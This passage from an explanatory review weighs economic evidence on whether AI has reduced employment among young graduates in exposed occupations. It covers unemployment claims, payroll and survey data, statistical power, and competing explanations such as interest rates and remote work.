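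- Claims from highly exposed workers in the information and professional services industries also jumped in 2023, and stayed high in professional services.

The timing of the rise in claims from exposed graduates fits the end of the pandemic technology boom better than AI. Claims peaked in mid-2023, when AI could do much less than it can now, and about two-thirds of the rise had reversed by May 2026. Some of that decline is seasonal, since claims tend to peak in summer. Hyman and colleagues agree that the initial rise probably had other causes, but they find it harder to explain without AI why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026.

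Six large employers that announced "AI-driven" cuts between March 2024 and April 2025 provided a test of whether unemployment claims would reveal AI layoffs. Claims by workers from those firms rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among highly exposed workers, and about 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks. This shows that the records pick up mass layoffs of exposed workers, but not that AI caused the cuts, because a firm may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

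Young people are largely missing from these records because many haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) instead used the Current Population Survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

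Unemployment among young graduates did not spike compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, the rate was nearly two points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

This can be true even if young people are getting fewer jobs in exposed occupations, because a graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst may take a job in a shop or a hospital. The 10% growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations fits that explanation. Such a graduate would not be counted as unemployed, whatever the job paid.

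Unemployment across all ages follows a similar pattern. *AI and Jobs: The Final Word* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a study for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. The difference was similar up to early 2026 under OpenAI's framework for sorting occupations.

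Those figures use Felten, Raj and Seamans' exposure score. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with four other measures and found broadly similar results. But on two of those measures, both based on ratings by language models, unemployment among the most exposed rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points relative to everyone else between 2022–23 and 2024–25.

### Switching occupation

To test whether workers were avoiding unemployment by leaving exposed occupations early, Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked what each worker was doing a year later. The most exposed workers changed occupation more often than others, but their rate had been roughly flat since mid-2022 and was below its pre-pandemic level. Their chance of moving to a less exposed occupation began falling in 2019 and remained well below its 2018 level. They were also the least likely to leave the labour force.

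So exposed workers were not rushing to leave their occupations, at least up to early 2025. This is weaker evidence that their jobs were secure, because worried workers may stay where they are if employers elsewhere are hiring less.

Coding errors would also hide a modest increase in switching. In the earlier example, 4% of workers really changed occupation, but miscoding made the measured rate 13.6%. If true switching rose by a quarter, to 5%, the measured rate would rise by less than a tenth, to 14.5%.

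### How small an effect these studies could find

"No significant effect" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the data are too noisy to show it. Researchers generally call an estimate statistically significant only when it is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty.

| Data | Outcome | Smallest difference likely to count as significant |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, no controls | Employment at 22–25, most against least exposed fifth | About 7 points |
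| ADP payrolls, all controls | The same | About 11 points |
| American Community Survey, 2022–24 | The same | About 3 points |

These are calculations from the standard errors and intervals that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. The survey's figure looks better partly because it covers only the error from sampling people, not the variation between occupations that would exist without AI. An effect exactly at the threshold would still go undetected about half the time.

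Monthly household surveys are much less reliable for detecting changes in small groups. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 8% are unemployed. A change between two summers would have to be about 2.4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the survey could easily miss a rise from 8% to 10%. Pooling several earlier summers helps, but the current summer's sample is still small.

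The California records count every claim, so they have no sampling error, but ordinary variation can still hide job losses. If 2,000 Californians in exposed occupations lost their jobs to AI every month, and 58% of them claimed benefits, there would be about 1,200 extra claims a month. Exposed occupations already produce tens of thousands of claims a month, with large seasonal swings, so 24,000 layoffs a year could go unnoticed.

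Hyman and colleagues' technical appendix also compares claims between pairs of groups each month, but it gives no standard errors. They cannot be estimated because there is only one figure per group per month and the model fits those figures exactly. The comparisons therefore describe what happened but do not show how often a gap of that size would arise by chance.

### What was already happening before ChatGPT

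The most direct challenge to blaming AI for job losses concerns when the losses began. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026; first published in January, revised in October) uses unemployment insurance records from across the United States for January 2015 to October 2025. It measures unemployment risk as Frank's earlier study did, based on how many people from each occupation group are claiming benefits.

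Unemployment risk is usually 20 to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap started to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. After the release, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off, though it later rose for computer and mathematical workers in a few states, including California and Washington.

The records count everyone who is still claiming benefits, so measured risk can rise even if layoffs don't. If 1,000 people start a claim each month and claim benefits for three months, there are 3,000 claimants at any time. If they take four months to find work, there are 4,000. California's figures count new claims, which may be one reason they look flatter than the national measure.

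Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study new graduates. They compared each graduating class with earlier ones at the same number of months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed tenth of jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. Recent graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, so the shortfall wasn't limited to exposed work.

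(An apparent finding that graduates entering exposed jobs now search for longer than their peers doesn't hold up. It mostly disappears when Frank and colleagues follow every class for the same length of time.)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the earlier trends. In their data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed from 2018–19 to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. They argue that the first 13 points of this fall reversed the pandemic boom, and that this reversal was roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

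This counters the claim that nothing new happened after 2022, but it doesn't show what did happen. A cause that began in early 2022, such as higher interest rates, could have helped undo the boom and then kept pushing employment down.

The lack of a sudden change in November 2022 is weak evidence against AI as the cause. Few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT in its first months, and AI has improved continuously since. If AI is responsible, the gap between more and less exposed occupations should grow as the technology improves and more firms use it.

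The shortfall for young workers has grown fairly steadily so far. By the same simple measure, it was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% eleven months later. It grew by about 0.5 percentage points a month in the first period and 0.4 in the second, with no sign of acceleration during a year of rapid progress in AI. Slow adoption could explain the steady growth, but so could a cause that has little to do with AI.

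### Interest rates, technology hiring, remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adding controls, which in effect compare occupations that are similar in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms present since 2018.

| Occupations made comparable by | Gap by June 2026 |
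|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether the work can be done from home | 17.3 points |
| Share of job postings offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 points |

The last estimate isn't statistically significant, and the one with degrees alone is only borderline.

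The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, about when unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise. Frank and colleagues find that the narrowing gap in risk between exposed and other occupations closely tracks the interest rate. Once their model lets exposed occupations respond differently to rates, the period after ChatGPT's release adds almost nothing to the explanation. The release appears to have a large effect only when the model leaves out this difference.

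Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found kept widening after interest rates levelled off and then fell. They also find that exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to rates than others, such as construction. But their sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

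Frank's test has a different weakness. Rates rose steeply only once in these years, so almost anything else that affected exposed occupations from 2022 onwards would also seem to track rates.

The decline extends beyond technology, so changes in technology hiring don't explain it well. Software firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and job advertisements for developers peaked in early 2022. A tax change that year also made developers more expensive, because firms could no longer deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, all at once. But the gap is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. In Frank's data, unemployment risk also rose early for office, business and engineering workers.

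Remote work may reduce junior hiring because nobody is in the office to train beginners, and many jobs that can be done from home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link. They also found a gap among occupations that can't be done remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

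Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is more available. So remote work remains a plausible explanation for part of the gap in the payroll data, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The payroll gap shrinks by about half when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for degrees. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that the market for new graduates is weak in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may instead be replacing the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education would remove part of AI's effect. It is also difficult to compare occupations with similar education levels, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

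The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline is that the decline depends on how people use AI. Using Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish tasks that people hand over to AI from tasks where AI helps them. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10% less in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handed-over tasks. The measure of AI help had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one with employment of workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But the study still compares different occupations, and those whose tasks people hand over to AI may have been doing badly for other reasons.

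### What would settle it

The explanations make different predictions, and researchers could test some of them with data that already exist or soon will.

| If the main cause is | We should see |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | The gap narrowing, perhaps after a delay, as rates fall |
| The end of the technology boom | Little or no gap outside technology jobs and firms |
| Remote work | Little or no gap where beginners and managers work in person |
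| AI | Larger falls at firms that use it, in the work it has newly become able to do |

The second prediction already looks wrong for the payroll sample. The last is the most useful because exposure scores only show where firms could use AI. Frank and colleagues call for data that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a Danish survey of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found essentially no effect on either, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. According to Frank and colleagues, in a second wave of Danish data, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, still with no measurable effect on earnings.

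This is strong evidence that chatbots did not quickly reduce existing workers' pay or hours. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because such a study doesn't follow the earnings of people who never got a job in an exposed occupation.

In an American study, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment declined from 2023 at firms that advertised for generative AI specialists, relative to firms that didn't. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment overall had already levelled off in mid-2022.

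In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the highest Claude use per worker. Those states may also have more technology firms, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the tech boom ending.

Even good data on adoption wouldn't fully solve the problem, because firms choose when to adopt. A company that is short of money may buy AI and stop recruiting graduates at the same time. Staggered introductions would help, especially if firms chose at random which offices got a tool first. Researchers could then compare hiring in offices that had the tool and offices that didn't have it yet.

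Firms might also cut hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work soon. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would then underestimate AI's effect. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do became more convinced that it could automate white-collar work, but didn't change their hiring plans to match.
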